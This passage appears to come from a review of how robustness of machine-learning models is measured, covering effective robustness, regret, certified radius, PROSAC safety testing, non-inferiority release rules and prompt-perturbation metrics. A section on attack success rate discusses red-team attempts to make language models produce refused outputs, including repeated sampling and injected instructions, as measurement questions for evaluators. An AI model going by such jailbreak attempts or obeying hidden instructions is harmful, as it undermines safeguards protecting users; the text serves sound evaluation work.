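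They did not settle for comparing drops, however. They asked what accuracy on new images one should expect from a model with a given standard accuracy. The difference between a model's actual and expected accuracy is its effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the new images, and β is a function that gives the expected value of acc₂. Ben Braiek and Khomh mistakenly print β as a number multiplied by acc₁.

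To find β, Taori and colleagues plotted the two accuracies of their 78 standard models and fitted a line. They first converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If the line has slope a and intercept b, then

logit β(x) = a · logit(x) + b.

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. The line explained almost all the variation between models on ImageNetV2. It fit less closely on one set of video frames (r² = 0.83), so the expected accuracy is a less reliable reference value there.

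Suppose a line fitted to many other road-sign classifiers predicts a mean altered accuracy of 81% for a model with A's clean accuracy, 72% for one with B's and 60% for one with C's. Effective robustness would then be −5 points for A, +1 for B and +11 for C. C has by far the highest effective robustness, although its actual accuracy in the altered conditions is the lowest of the three.

Taori and colleagues recognised that a model could gain effective robustness by getting worse, so they added another metric, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f). It measures the change in a model's accuracy on the new images after an attempt to make it more robust. They call this "relative robustness", a much narrower meaning than usual. The two metrics can have opposite signs. On one test with video frames, models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for models based on ResNet-50,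 the average change in accuracy on the altered test was −8.5 points. Such models did better than expected given their reduced standard accuracy, but a user would have been better off with the originals.

Researchers still use effective robustness, but results can depend heavily on the quality of the test labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) fitted a line to 67 conventional classifiers on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images. It then assessed 22 models that match images with text and had no specific training for the task. With the original labels, these models were on average 3.7 points below the line. Correcting wrong labels and refitting the line put them 2.1 points above it and changed their order considerably. On the half of the benchmark where people made the corrections, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 points, still below the line, so the evidence that these models are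 above the trend is rather weak.

### The best available model

Regret uses the best result in each condition as the reference value, so it depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose a fourth road-sign classifier, D, goes on sale. It gets 99% under noise but only 60% under blur, 50% in fog and 45% at night. Its mean accuracy of 63.5% is the lowest of the four. The regrets are now:

| Model | Noise | Blur | Fog | Night | Largest | Largest without D |
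|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| B | 19 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 19 | 10 |
| C | 27 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 27 | 18 |
| D | 0 | 28 | 24 | 25 | 28 | – |

Adding D to the comparison moves A ahead of B when models are ranked by largest regret, although neither A nor B has changed and D comes last. This happens because D's excellent result under noise nearly doubles B's largest regret. Mean regret is less sensitive to the addition. It rises by 2.25 points for each of the original three models, so their order stays the same.

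Decision theorists object that a choice between A and B should depend only on A and B, a principle they call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A buyer who prefers B but switches to A after hearing that D is also available seems to be making a mistake. In practice, a company that sells A could also improve A's ranking by persuading the testers to include D.

One reply is that D is relevant because it shows what was possible. If noise turns out to be the condition that matters, a buyer who chose B will have given up 19 points of accuracy instead of 10, and someone who wants to avoid that disappointment has a reason to reconsider. This reply is fairly convincing for water planning, where a city will experience only one of the possible futures and could have prepared for it. It is less convincing for a camera that encounters noise, fog and darkness in the same week, because no buyer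 could have had both D's accuracy under noise and A's accuracy in fog unless the car could switch between models.

Another option is to accept the dependence but try to control it. The testers can fix the list of models before seeing any results and publish the list with the scores. They can also remove any model that another model equals or beats in every condition, since this never changes the best result in a column. This rule would keep D, which is the best under noise. To exclude D for being poor overall, the testers would need a minimum accuracy standard, which is an absolute measure.

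A third option is to replace the best model with a fixed benchmark for each condition, which McPhail and colleagues note some planners do. Adding new models then doesn't change the scores. But if the benchmark is perfect accuracy in every condition, regret is just the error rate, which involves no comparison with other models. The largest regrets are then 48 for A, 34 for B, 30 for C and 55 for D, and C ranks first because it has the highest worst-case accuracy.

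The objection matters most when people will use the score for a long time. A town choosing once from a shortlist can calculate regret over the models it could buy, including D if it is on the list. A regret score on a product's data sheet could be out of date as soon as a competitor releases a new model.

### What absolute figures hide

An absolute measure depends on the test but not on other models' scores. Without the night images, A's mean accuracy would be 84% instead of 76%, and the share of night images can also determine which classifier ranks first.

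Real benchmarks contain this kind of weighting, often unstated. Seven of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C are kinds of noise or blur, and none is rotation or an object blocking the view. In their 2019 paper, Laugros and colleagues trained a classifier on each of three kinds of noise and found that each one also coped well with the other two. They got a similar result for four kinds of blur. They concluded that several such tests largely measure the same ability, and kept only one kind of noise and one kind of blur in their own benchmark. A model that copes well with noise and blur therefore has an advantage in the ImageNet-C average that it would not have in theirs.

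Labels such as "mild" and "severe" don't make results comparable. Saxena and colleagues found that their lowest level of glass blur, which makes a picture look as if seen through frosted glass, reduced accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on one set of questions. Their highest level of darkening reduced it by only 1.6 points. The average accuracy under "mild" alterations therefore depends heavily on which alterations the designers included.

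Some test sets are selected using another model's results. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one ResNet-50 model misclassified. Accuracy on it is an absolute measure, since one can calculate it for a new model without testing any other, but a collection based on a different model's mistakes could give different results. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy on it rose steeply among models with higher standard accuracy.

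The meaning of a score can also change as training data changes. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that models now learn from huge collections of web images, which already include blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so a high score on ImageNet-C might show that a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions or only that it has seen these ones before. The paper introduces six new types of distortion that should be unfamiliar even to such models. It also reports tests of people on the distorted images, in which the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

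Windmann and colleagues chose the severity of their sensor faults to make results comparable across datasets, rather than estimating it from how often faults occur in the field. They intend the benchmark for screening models and say that anyone who wants to deploy a model should also test it against the faults recorded in their own system.

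## Threshold and indicator measures

An indicator measure gives the level of performance, while a threshold measure shows whether, or how often, performance reaches a level fixed in advance. Model A's 74% accuracy in fog is an indicator reading. If the requirement is 70%, the threshold reading is that A passes. A reader can check the 74% against any other requirement but cannot recover it from the pass alone.

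### Where the threshold sits

A robustness test can contain thresholds in three places.

| Threshold | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance | how good is good enough | at least 70% of signs read correctly |
| Perturbation budget | how large a change the model must withstand | no pixel altered by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255 |
| Accepted probability of failure | how often the test may wrongly pass a model | at most 5% of the time |

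The required performance can be a limit on how far a prediction moves when someone alters the input, rather than a level of accuracy. Zhang and Frank (2026) set such a limit in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* for models that predict a number, such as a steering angle. They write this limit as ε, the symbol most papers use for the perturbation budget.

Accuracy under a fixed attack budget can be either a threshold or an indicator measure, depending on what counts as performance. Suppose a classifier gets 57% of images right under attacks of up to 8 levels. If performance means accuracy and the attack is the condition, 57% is an indicator measure with no pass mark. But if performance means the size of the change each image withstands, 8 levels is the pass mark and 57% is the share of images that reach it. Under the second view, this figure can be compared with the average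 change the images withstand.

### Two confusing uses of "indicator"

An indicator function, which Zhang and Frank describe as "a 0/1 test", equals 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. Despite its name, it is used to build threshold measures. The pass fraction, for example, is the average over all conditions of 1{f(x, s) ≥ τ}, where τ is the required performance. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same function to count an image as correct only if its proven safety margin is at least ε.

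Ben Braiek and Khomh call reproducibility and explainability "robustness indicators". Copies of a model retrained with different random seeds may disagree on difficult inputs, or a map of the pixels that most influenced an answer may look inconsistent when the inputs change. Developers can treat such signs as warnings of trouble, but they don't measure performance under any particular condition.

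### Adversarial frequency and adversarial severity

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed one measure of each kind for attacks on image classifiers. They start from ρ, the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier change its answer. The size of a change is the largest alteration to any single pixel. They then define

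adversarial frequency: φ(ε) = P(ρ ≤ ε)

adversarial severity: μ(ε) = E(ρ | ρ ≤ ε).

Frequency is the share of images on which an attack within the budget ε can succeed, so it is a threshold measure. Severity is the size of the smallest successful change, averaged over those images. It is an indicator measure, although ε determines which images are included.

A smaller value of μ is worse, because a smaller change is enough to fool the classifier. The phrase "low adversarial severity" is easy to misread, because Bastani and colleagues use it for a network whose failures are mild and whose μ is therefore high. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats this usage a few lines after explaining that a smaller value means a less robust model.

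The two measures can disagree. Bastani and colleagues took LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and trained one copy further on adversarial examples from an older search algorithm and another on examples from their own algorithm. They measured the original and both copies with each algorithm, using a budget of 20 levels.

| Network | Frequency (older search) | Severity (older search) | Frequency (new search) | Severity (new search) |
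|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 11.9 | 7.15% | 12.4 |
| Trained on older search's examples | 0.99% | 10.9 | 6.97% | 12.4 |
| Trained on new search's examples | 1.12% | 12.2 | 5.03% | 11.7 |

The older search finds the fewest vulnerable images in the network trained on its examples, but those images fail at the smallest changes. The new search finds several times as many vulnerable images in every network, so its estimates are closer to the truth. Those estimates show that training on the older search's examples hardly helped and that the other copy is clearly the most robust by frequency. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency usually more important than severity, which they use to compare networks with similar frequencies.

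Severity can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose two images fail within the budget, one at 5 levels and one at 19, so the severity is 12. If developers strengthen the model until the second image withstands 25 levels, that image drops out of the average and the severity falls to 5, even though neither image has become easier to attack. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) describes severity as the expected smallest distance over all inputs, with no ε. This is a different quantity with the same name, and it doesn't have this problem.

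### One curve, two readings

The average over all inputs has a simple connection with accuracy at a fixed budget. Let r be the smallest harmful perturbation for an image, meaning the smallest change that makes the model get it wrong, with r = 0 if the model already gets it wrong. For any budget ε above zero, let S(ε) be the share of images with r ≥ ε. Plotted against ε, this share forms a curve that can only fall or stay level. The height of the curve at one chosen ε is a threshold reading. The area under the whole curve is an indicator reading, because

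∫₀^∞ S(ε) dε = mean of r.

To see why, suppose one of the n images has an r of 3. It adds 1/n to the height of the curve at every budget up to 3 and nothing after that, so it adds 3/n to the area. The total area is therefore the sum of all the r values divided by n, which is their mean.

Suppose two new invented classifiers, E and F, get the same five images right, and an attacker needs the following changes to fool them.

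| Classifier | Smallest harmful perturbation for each image | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1, 1, 2, 2, 14 | 4.0 |
| F | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.4 |

The curves have these heights:

| Budget ε | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share for E | 100% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share for F | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% |

E's curve stays at 100% up to a budget of 1, at 60% up to 2 and at 20% up to 14. The area is 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 × 12 = 4, the same as the mean. F's area is 3 + 0.4 = 3.4. E has the higher mean because one image is very hard to attack, even though F is better at every budget between 1 and 4. At a budget of 5, frequency and severity also rank E and F differently. An attacker can fool E on 80% of the images and F on all of them, but the average change needed is 1.5 for E's vulnerable images and 3.4 for F's.

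*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting such curves instead of results at a single budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, plotted the share of images that fail rather than the share that survive, and found that the curves of real models often cross. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared four methods of training a classifier to resist attacks. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, had the lowest error of the four (38%) at a budget of 1 level out of 255, the third lowest (68%) at 4 levels, and the highest (92%) at 8 levels, where the best method had 73%.

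Testing at a few more budgets doesn't fully solve this. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two sets of budgets that share no budget, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every budget in the first set and the other does better at every budget in the second. Their curves for real models rely on estimates of r from strong attacks, because calculating r exactly is usually too slow, and a better attack might find smaller harmful changes.

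### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

An attack can show that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is safe. A certificate gives a certified radius, a distance within which no attack can change the model's answer. The true r may be larger.

Randomized smoothing is a common way to obtain certificates for large models. The smoothed classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. If p is the probability of that answer, a simple formula for the radius is

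R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Since p has to be estimated from a limited number of copies, the certificate also needs an accepted probability of failure. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls this the risk level, α. In a standard test, researchers use 100,000 noisy copies per image and accept a failure probability of 0.1%.

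Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The average certified radius is the mean radius over the test set, counting zero for images the model gets wrong. Zhai and colleagues report both and note that the average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. They added the average because two models are hard to compare unless one is better at every radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, their model had a certified accuracy of 59% at a radius of 0.5, against 57% for an earlier method. At a radius of 0.75, it had 43% against 47%. Their model had the higher average certified radius, 0.556 against 0.538.

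*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that a useless classifier can get an excellent average certified radius. A model that gives every image the same label never changes its answer, so its certified radius grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases. The paper compares such a model with one that has p = 0.9 for the correct answer on every image, using two equally common classes and σ = 1.

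| Noisy copies per image | Same label for everything | p = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice, and with more than 200 copies the useless model stays ahead, even though it gets half the images wrong and the other model gets them all right.

This happens because the radius rises steeply as p approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7 to its radius, the same amount as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image. To test whether researchers had been gaining mainly on easy images, Sun and colleagues trained a model to concentrate on them, partly by discarding hard images during training. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this model had an average certified radius of 0.760, higher than any earlier method they tested and well above the 0.562 from ordinary training with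 noise. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was also higher than the ordinary method's, at 38.9% against 23.7%, but at radius zero it classified only 59.3% of images correctly, against 68.7%.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii instead, with the same number of copies and the same failure probability for every model. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius has the advantage of a threshold measure, because it gives no credit for surplus margin on easy images. It can still fail an image unfairly, because the certificate depends on the method of proof. The simple formula gives no useful radius when p, the probability of the most common answer, is 0.5 or less, but *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* describes an alternative that also uses the probability of the second most common answer. If these probabilities are 0.45 and 0.20, the alternative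 gives a radius of about 0.36σ for the same model and image.

For a model that predicts a number, the certified radius depends on the tolerance as well. In the simplest version of Zhang and Frank's method, it is

R = σ √ln(1 + ε²/C),

where ε is the largest acceptable movement of the prediction and C is the variance of the predictions on noisy copies. If the standard deviation of a predicted steering angle is 2 degrees, a tolerance of 2 degrees gives a radius of 0.83σ, and a tolerance of 4 degrees gives 1.27σ. The tolerance is a threshold on performance, while the radius is an indicator of how large a change the model can withstand.

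### PROSAC's two thresholds

A model may pass a test because the sample of images happened to be easy. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, allow for this with one threshold on the risk from attacks and another on the chance of a wrong verdict. They define adversarial risk as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly before an attack and incorrectly after it. Attackers can choose settings such as the number of steps, so the relevant figure is the risk under the worst setting, R*. The budget stays fixed, since no useful model could withstand an attacker who was free to make any change at all. A model is (α, ζ)-safe if

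P(declare the risk acceptable | R* > α) ≤ ζ.

The procedure starts by assuming that the model is unsafe. For each attacker setting, the tester attacks a sample of images and calculates a p-value, an upper limit on the probability of seeing so few successful attacks if the true risk were above α. The tester declares the model safe only if the largest p-value over all the settings is at most ζ. Trying every setting would take too long for large models, so Feng and colleagues use an algorithm that chooses the next setting from the results so far. In a trial with 100 settings, the algorithm gave a more cautious p-value than an exhaustive search once it had run for enough rounds.

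Feng and colleagues set α at 10% and ζ at 5% and used 1,000 ImageNet images. For a single attacker setting, their formula then allows about 80 successful attacks rather than 100. The lower limit gives more confidence that a model that passes meets the 10% requirement. A model with a true risk of 9% would meet the requirement but pass only about 15% of such tests. They acknowledge that their method limits the probability of passing an unsafe model but not the probability of failing a safe one.

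They tested nine image classifiers with several kinds of attack. Larger models were generally safer than smaller ones of the same type. Vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, were safer than ResNets, which build up their analysis from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Adversarial training generally improved safety but considerably reduced accuracy on unattacked images.

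This matters because the certificate doesn't cover ordinary accuracy. A model that is always wrong has an adversarial risk of zero, since an attacker has no correct answers to change, so it would pass. A buyer needs a separate requirement for accuracy on clean inputs. ζ is also not the probability that a certified model is unsafe. A laboratory that tested only unsafe models would issue few certificates, but all of them would be wrong.

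### Moving the pass mark

The choice of pass mark can matter more than the choice of model. Of the three road-sign classifiers, C has the highest pass fraction at a pass mark of 70%, but not at 65% or 75%.

| Pass mark | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| 70% | 3/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 |
| 75% | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0/4 |

At a threshold of 65%, B and C tie for first place. At 75%, C drops to last. All of C's results lie between 70% and 72%, so they all pass at any threshold below 70% and all fail at any threshold above 72%. A's results are more spread out, so its pass fraction changes less.

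A model's mean accuracy doesn't depend on a pass mark, but it equals the model's pass fraction averaged over every possible mark from 0% to 100%. This holds for the same reason that the area under the robustness curve equals the mean of r. A buyer who ranks models by mean accuracy therefore gives a pass mark of 20%, which no road authority would accept, the same weight as one of 70%.

### Are thresholds worth the lost information?

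Thresholds suit decisions in which some level of performance separates success from failure. A strong spring in one car's accelerator pedal doesn't compensate for a weak one in another car. An average allows such compensation, as when one very secure image raises the average for classifier E. A buyer also has to accept or reject a model, and setting the requirement before the test makes it harder to adjust the standard to favour a particular model.

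The drawback of a threshold measure is that it treats all results on the same side of the mark as equal. With a mark of 70%, a model that gets 69% at night fails just as one that gets 20% does. Zhang and Frank make a related complaint about earlier certificates for numerical predictions, which check only whether the model's outputs fall inside an acceptable region. They argue that this discards information about how quickly the output changes. By using that information, they could guarantee larger radii on a task of estimating how far a handwritten digit had been rotated. Although they still kept a tolerance, they object to simplifying the measurements too early. Testers can avoid much of the loss of information by recording the full results and applying the pass mark last.

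The particular thresholds that researchers use are harder to defend. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for a single perturbation budget, and only five examined a wide range. Certain budgets had become customary for each dataset, but Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reasons for them. They argue that a sensible budget depends on the data and the distance measure. A required accuracy is often easier to justify. For example, a road authority can work out how many signs a car may miss before it becomes dangerous. Even then, publishing results for nearby thresholds would show the authority that C loses its perfect score at 75%.

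A fixed threshold also gives developers a target. Risse and colleagues describe how training could leave images just beyond the reach of an attack at the chosen budget, which would improve the score without making the model much safer. They found a bend in the curve at about the training budget for models trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, which they treat as a possible sign of this problem rather than proof. A curve can help testers detect the problem but can't prevent it.

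*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo et al., 2024) defines specification overfitting as improving a system's score on a specified metric, such as one for robustness or fairness, at the expense of its main task or other requirements. It surveys 74 influential papers that measure such properties. In 62 of them, researchers also tried to improve the score, but only 48 examined the effect on other metrics, and 59 gave no advice on how developers should use the results. The survey also criticises the EU's AI Act for implicitly assuming that changing a system to meet a threshold won't harm its overall performance.

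The problem also affects measures without thresholds, such as the average certified radius. Researchers raised this average by neglecting hard images, and seven of the papers that Sun and colleagues reviewed claimed the best results to date based on it alone. Roth and colleagues describe checks that apply to either kind of measure, such as using more than one metric for the same requirement and examining performance on subgroups of the data. A developer who has trained a classifier to withstand changes of 8 levels could, for example, also test it at 6 and 10 levels, with a different attack, and on the rarest signs.

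## Metrics that are hard to classify

Some common metrics are hard to place in the planners' table. A few combine a comparison with a threshold, which puts them in the cell that McPhail and colleagues left in brackets. Others measure whether a model's answers change, regardless of their quality, and still others add several scores together.

### Non-inferiority tests

Developers who replace a model don't always need the new one to perform better. It may be cheaper or easier to interpret, and for such cases *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test, which asks whether the new model is worse than the old one by less than a margin fixed in advance. The test starts from the assumption that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the data have to overturn it. If D is the measured difference in performance (new minus old) and σ is its standard error, the new model passes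 when

D − zσ ≥ −δ,

where δ is the margin and z depends on the accepted probability of passing a bad model (z = 1.645 for 5%).

Suppose a town uses classifier B, the manufacturer offers an update, B2, and the margin is 2 points. On 1,000 night images, B reads 660 signs correctly and B2 reads 655, a difference of −0.5 points. B2 misreads 65 signs that B read correctly and correctly reads 60 that B misread. These 125 disagreements give a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the left side of the formula is about −2.3. B2 fails, although its measured loss is well within the margin. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, the left side would be −1.4 and B2 would pass.

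The amount of data also limits how small a useful margin can be. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 accuracy points, which it describes as the smallest its paired comparisons can show. It advises users to choose a smaller margin if errors would have serious consequences for them.

A more lenient rule releases an update unless the data show that it is too much worse. This changes the minus sign before zσ to a plus, so greater uncertainty makes an update easier to release. On the 1,000 night images, B2 would pass even with a measured loss of 3 points. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compared this rule with the non-inferiority rule in simulations with 32 slices, which are parts of the test data such as languages or customer groups. The tolerance was 2 points, and the simulated update was 2.2 points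 worse than the old model on one slice. The lenient rule released it in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%.

The stricter rule can reject almost everything when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on small networks that classify handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images per digit and a tolerance of 3 percentage points. Every proposed update failed, including some that were more accurate on average. With 36 images and a 5% error rate, the general-purpose bound they used subtracts about 41 points from the measured difference. To pass, an update would have had to be 38 points more accurate than a model with about 95% accuracy, which is impossible.

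A release rule that requires each new version to be at least as robust as the last has a margin of zero. An update exactly as robust as the old model would then pass a test at the 5% significance level only about one time in twenty. A positive margin solves this problem, but Zhang and colleagues point out that tolerated losses add up over many releases. Five updates that each lose 1.5 points would lower B's night accuracy from 66% to 58.5%, even though each loss is within a 2-point margin.

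One proposed remedy is to compare every release with the same early version. If the test images also stay the same, that version's accuracy is constant, and the rule becomes an absolute threshold of 64% accuracy at night. The release rule therefore stays relative only if the reference accuracy changes.

The reference point can also be the same model's performance on other data. *Suitability Filter* (2025) estimates how likely each of a classifier's answers is to be correct, then uses these estimates to test whether the classifier does worse on a user's data than on its test data by more than a set margin. Like other comparisons of a model with itself, this test can pass a classifier that does equally badly on both datasets.

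### Does this cell need its brackets?

McPhail and colleagues excluded the methods in the relative threshold cell because they "do not quantify robustness explicitly". A single non-inferiority test also ends in a yes or a no. But this answer can serve as the transformed value in the first of their three steps. Ignoring sampling error, and writing b for the old model,

f′(x, s) = 1 if f(x, s) ≥ f(b, s) − δ, and 0 otherwise.

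Averaging these values over the conditions gives a robustness score. Taking the worst value gives Zhang and colleagues' rule that an update must pass on every slice. With B as the old model and a margin of zero, A scores 3/4 and C scores 2/4, as in the earlier table. With a margin of 8 points, A still scores 3/4 because it is 14 points behind B at night, but C's score rises to 4/4. The reason for excluding the crossover methods doesn't apply to non-inferiority tests, which fit in the table without any change.

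Reporting the smallest margin at which a model passes every condition would turn the test into a relative indicator, because that margin is the model's worst shortfall against B. The margin is 14 points for A and 8 for C.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses a relative threshold measure, the negative flip rate, that treats each image as a condition. It is the share of images that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. B2's rate on the 1,000 night images is 6.5%, although its accuracy fell by only half a point. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found the same pattern under attack, where an update could improve robustness overall and still fail on adversarial examples that the old model had resisted. A rule requiring a model to be "no less robust than the last version" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether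 it applies to the average or to every case.

### Attack success rate

Testers often try to make a language model produce something it should refuse, and a judge, usually another model, decides whether they succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the attack success rate is the share of goals the attacker achieves, not the share of attempts that work, and that researchers differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal.

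The number of attempts can matter more than the method of attack. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method had 392 attempts per goal and the other had one. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model, 50 times each, with a setting that made its outputs very random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for single attempts, though with a different judge.

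Errors by the judge can also create a difference between equally safe models. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true success rate of 50% and a judge is right 80% of the time about each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the real successes against the first model and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, but catches 76% and wrongly counts 16% for the second model.

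Attack success rate is absolute, because a tester can calculate it for one model alone. As with accuracy under a fixed attack budget, whether it is a threshold or an indicator measure depends on what the tester defines as a condition, so the tester has to state that definition before classifying it. If each request is a condition, the model passes or fails each one, and the success rate is a threshold measure equal to one minus the pass fraction. If each type of attack is a condition, the success rate measures performance under that condition and is an indicator.

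Attack success rate is a relative measure when its denominator counts only the inputs the model got right before the attack, as in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023). (The printed formula adds up a separate ratio for each input, which would mean dividing by zero whenever the model was wrong before the attack, so the sensible reading is one total divided by another.) Suppose one model's correct answers fall from 80 to 60 out of 100 under attack, and another's fall from 40 to 32. If the attacks never turn a wrong answer into a right one, the success rates are 25% and 20%. As with the robustness score, the less accurate model looks more robust.

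### Performance drop rate

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, altered prompts with typing errors, synonyms, irrelevant sentences and translated wording, and measured the effect on tasks from grammar to mathematics. They introduced the performance drop rate:

PDR = 1 − (score with the altered prompt) / (score with the original prompt).

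This metric is one minus the robustness score described earlier, so it is a relative indicator, measured against the model's own clean performance. For the two models in the previous example, it gives the same 25% and 20% as the attack success rate. *Robustness Over Time* (2023), which compares successive versions of language models, reports it alongside the clean score and the score under attack, so readers can also see the absolute level.

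In the 2023 tests, the average drop ranged from 8% for GPT-4 and UL2 to 69% for Vicuna. GPT-4's figure is not fully comparable with the others, because Zhu and colleagues found GPT-4 too expensive to attack directly and instead reused prompts designed to mislead ChatGPT. On two of the 13 datasets, GPT-4's average drop was negative (−3% and −2%), meaning it performed slightly better with the altered prompts.

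Negative values cause more trouble when researchers calculate the PDR for each question and then average the results. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a score that rises from 0.1 to 0.8, for a PDR of −7, and one that falls from 0.8 to 0.1, for a PDR of 0.875. The two changes are equal and opposite, but their average PDR is about −3, which looks like a large improvement.

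The performance drop rate (PDR) is undefined if the original score is zero and the altered one is not. Ackerman and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. It answered the original question wrongly but answered two of five variants correctly, one of which only put the question in capital letters. The PDR would be 1 − 0.4/0. Researchers usually leave such questions out, which biases the average because it removes cases where rewording helped.

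Ackerman and colleagues instead use Cohen's h, a standard statistic for comparing two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √(altered score) − 2 arcsin √(original score).

h is defined for every pair of scores, and reversing a change only reverses its sign. The rise and fall in the paper's example give 1.57 and −1.57. The paper also averages the absolute value of h, so that gains and losses don't cancel. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3 had a signed average of −0.04 and an unsigned average of 0.15, on a scale where the maximum is 1. Its accuracy on individual questions therefore changed by much more, on average, than its small overall loss.

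Both versions of h are relative indicators. Statisticians have rules of thumb for which values of h count as small, medium or large, and Ackerman and colleagues suggest that a tester could call a model non-robust if the difference is at least "small". That would make h a relative threshold measure.

### Stability of answers

Some recent measures ignore whether the answer is correct. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) rewords a prompt k times, makes the model choose its most probable next word at every step to remove randomness, and calculates the share of the k answers that agree with the most common one. Semantic stability is the average of this share over many prompts. If four of five rewordings get the same answer, the share is 80%, even if that answer is false.

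Measuring stability reveals inconsistent answers that average accuracy can miss. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording changed whether the answer was correct for up to 23% of questions, and that up to 47% of sets of rewordings contained conflicting answers. The second figure can be higher because it also includes conflicts between wrong answers.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proposes two further measures. R_class is the share of inputs for which no small change alters the model's decision. R_stab is based on the largest average difference that any small change can cause in the model's probabilities for each next word. Unlike R_class, R_stab can register a slight loss of confidence before the decision changes.

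Semantic stability, R_stab and R_class compare a model's outputs with one another, so they fit best in the relative column. Semantic stability and R_stab give a degree of agreement and are indicators, while R_class gives each input a pass or a fail and is a threshold measure. However, the table's definitions refer to performance, and all three measures can be computed without knowing the correct answers. To include them, the definition of a relative measure has to cover comparisons of outputs as well as of performance. Testers should then state which of the two they compared, because a model with perfectly stable outputs can still perform badly.

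Stability can still set a limit on vulnerability. Let V be the probability that an attack leads to an undesirable output, which testers estimate with the attack success rate. Maloyan proves that

V ≤ β + 1 − R_class,

where β is the probability of an undesirable output without any attack. If a model keeps its decision on 90% of inputs and misbehaves on 5% of ordinary ones, then V is at most 15%. The proof covers only attacks that stay within the small changes used to calculate R_class. Instructions hidden in a document, or elaborate attempts to talk a model out of a refusal, usually go beyond them, and for these Maloyan offers a curve fitted to data instead of a guarantee.

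### Agents that control a power grid

For a system that acts, a changed output can be harmless or disastrous depending on what happens next. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested an agent that recommends ways to relieve overloaded power lines, such as switching connections at a substation. The agent learned by trial and error to earn a numerical reward in a simulation of a small grid. The researchers altered the measurements the agent received but not the grid itself.

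The experiments used three sources of disturbance. One introduced random faults, such as missing or incorrect readings, which lasted half an hour on average. Another altered the readings by up to 10% at every step to make the agent's preferred action look less attractive. The third was an attacker that had learned when and how to interfere. The results are averages over 35 runs, each lasting up to four weeks (8,064 five-minute steps).

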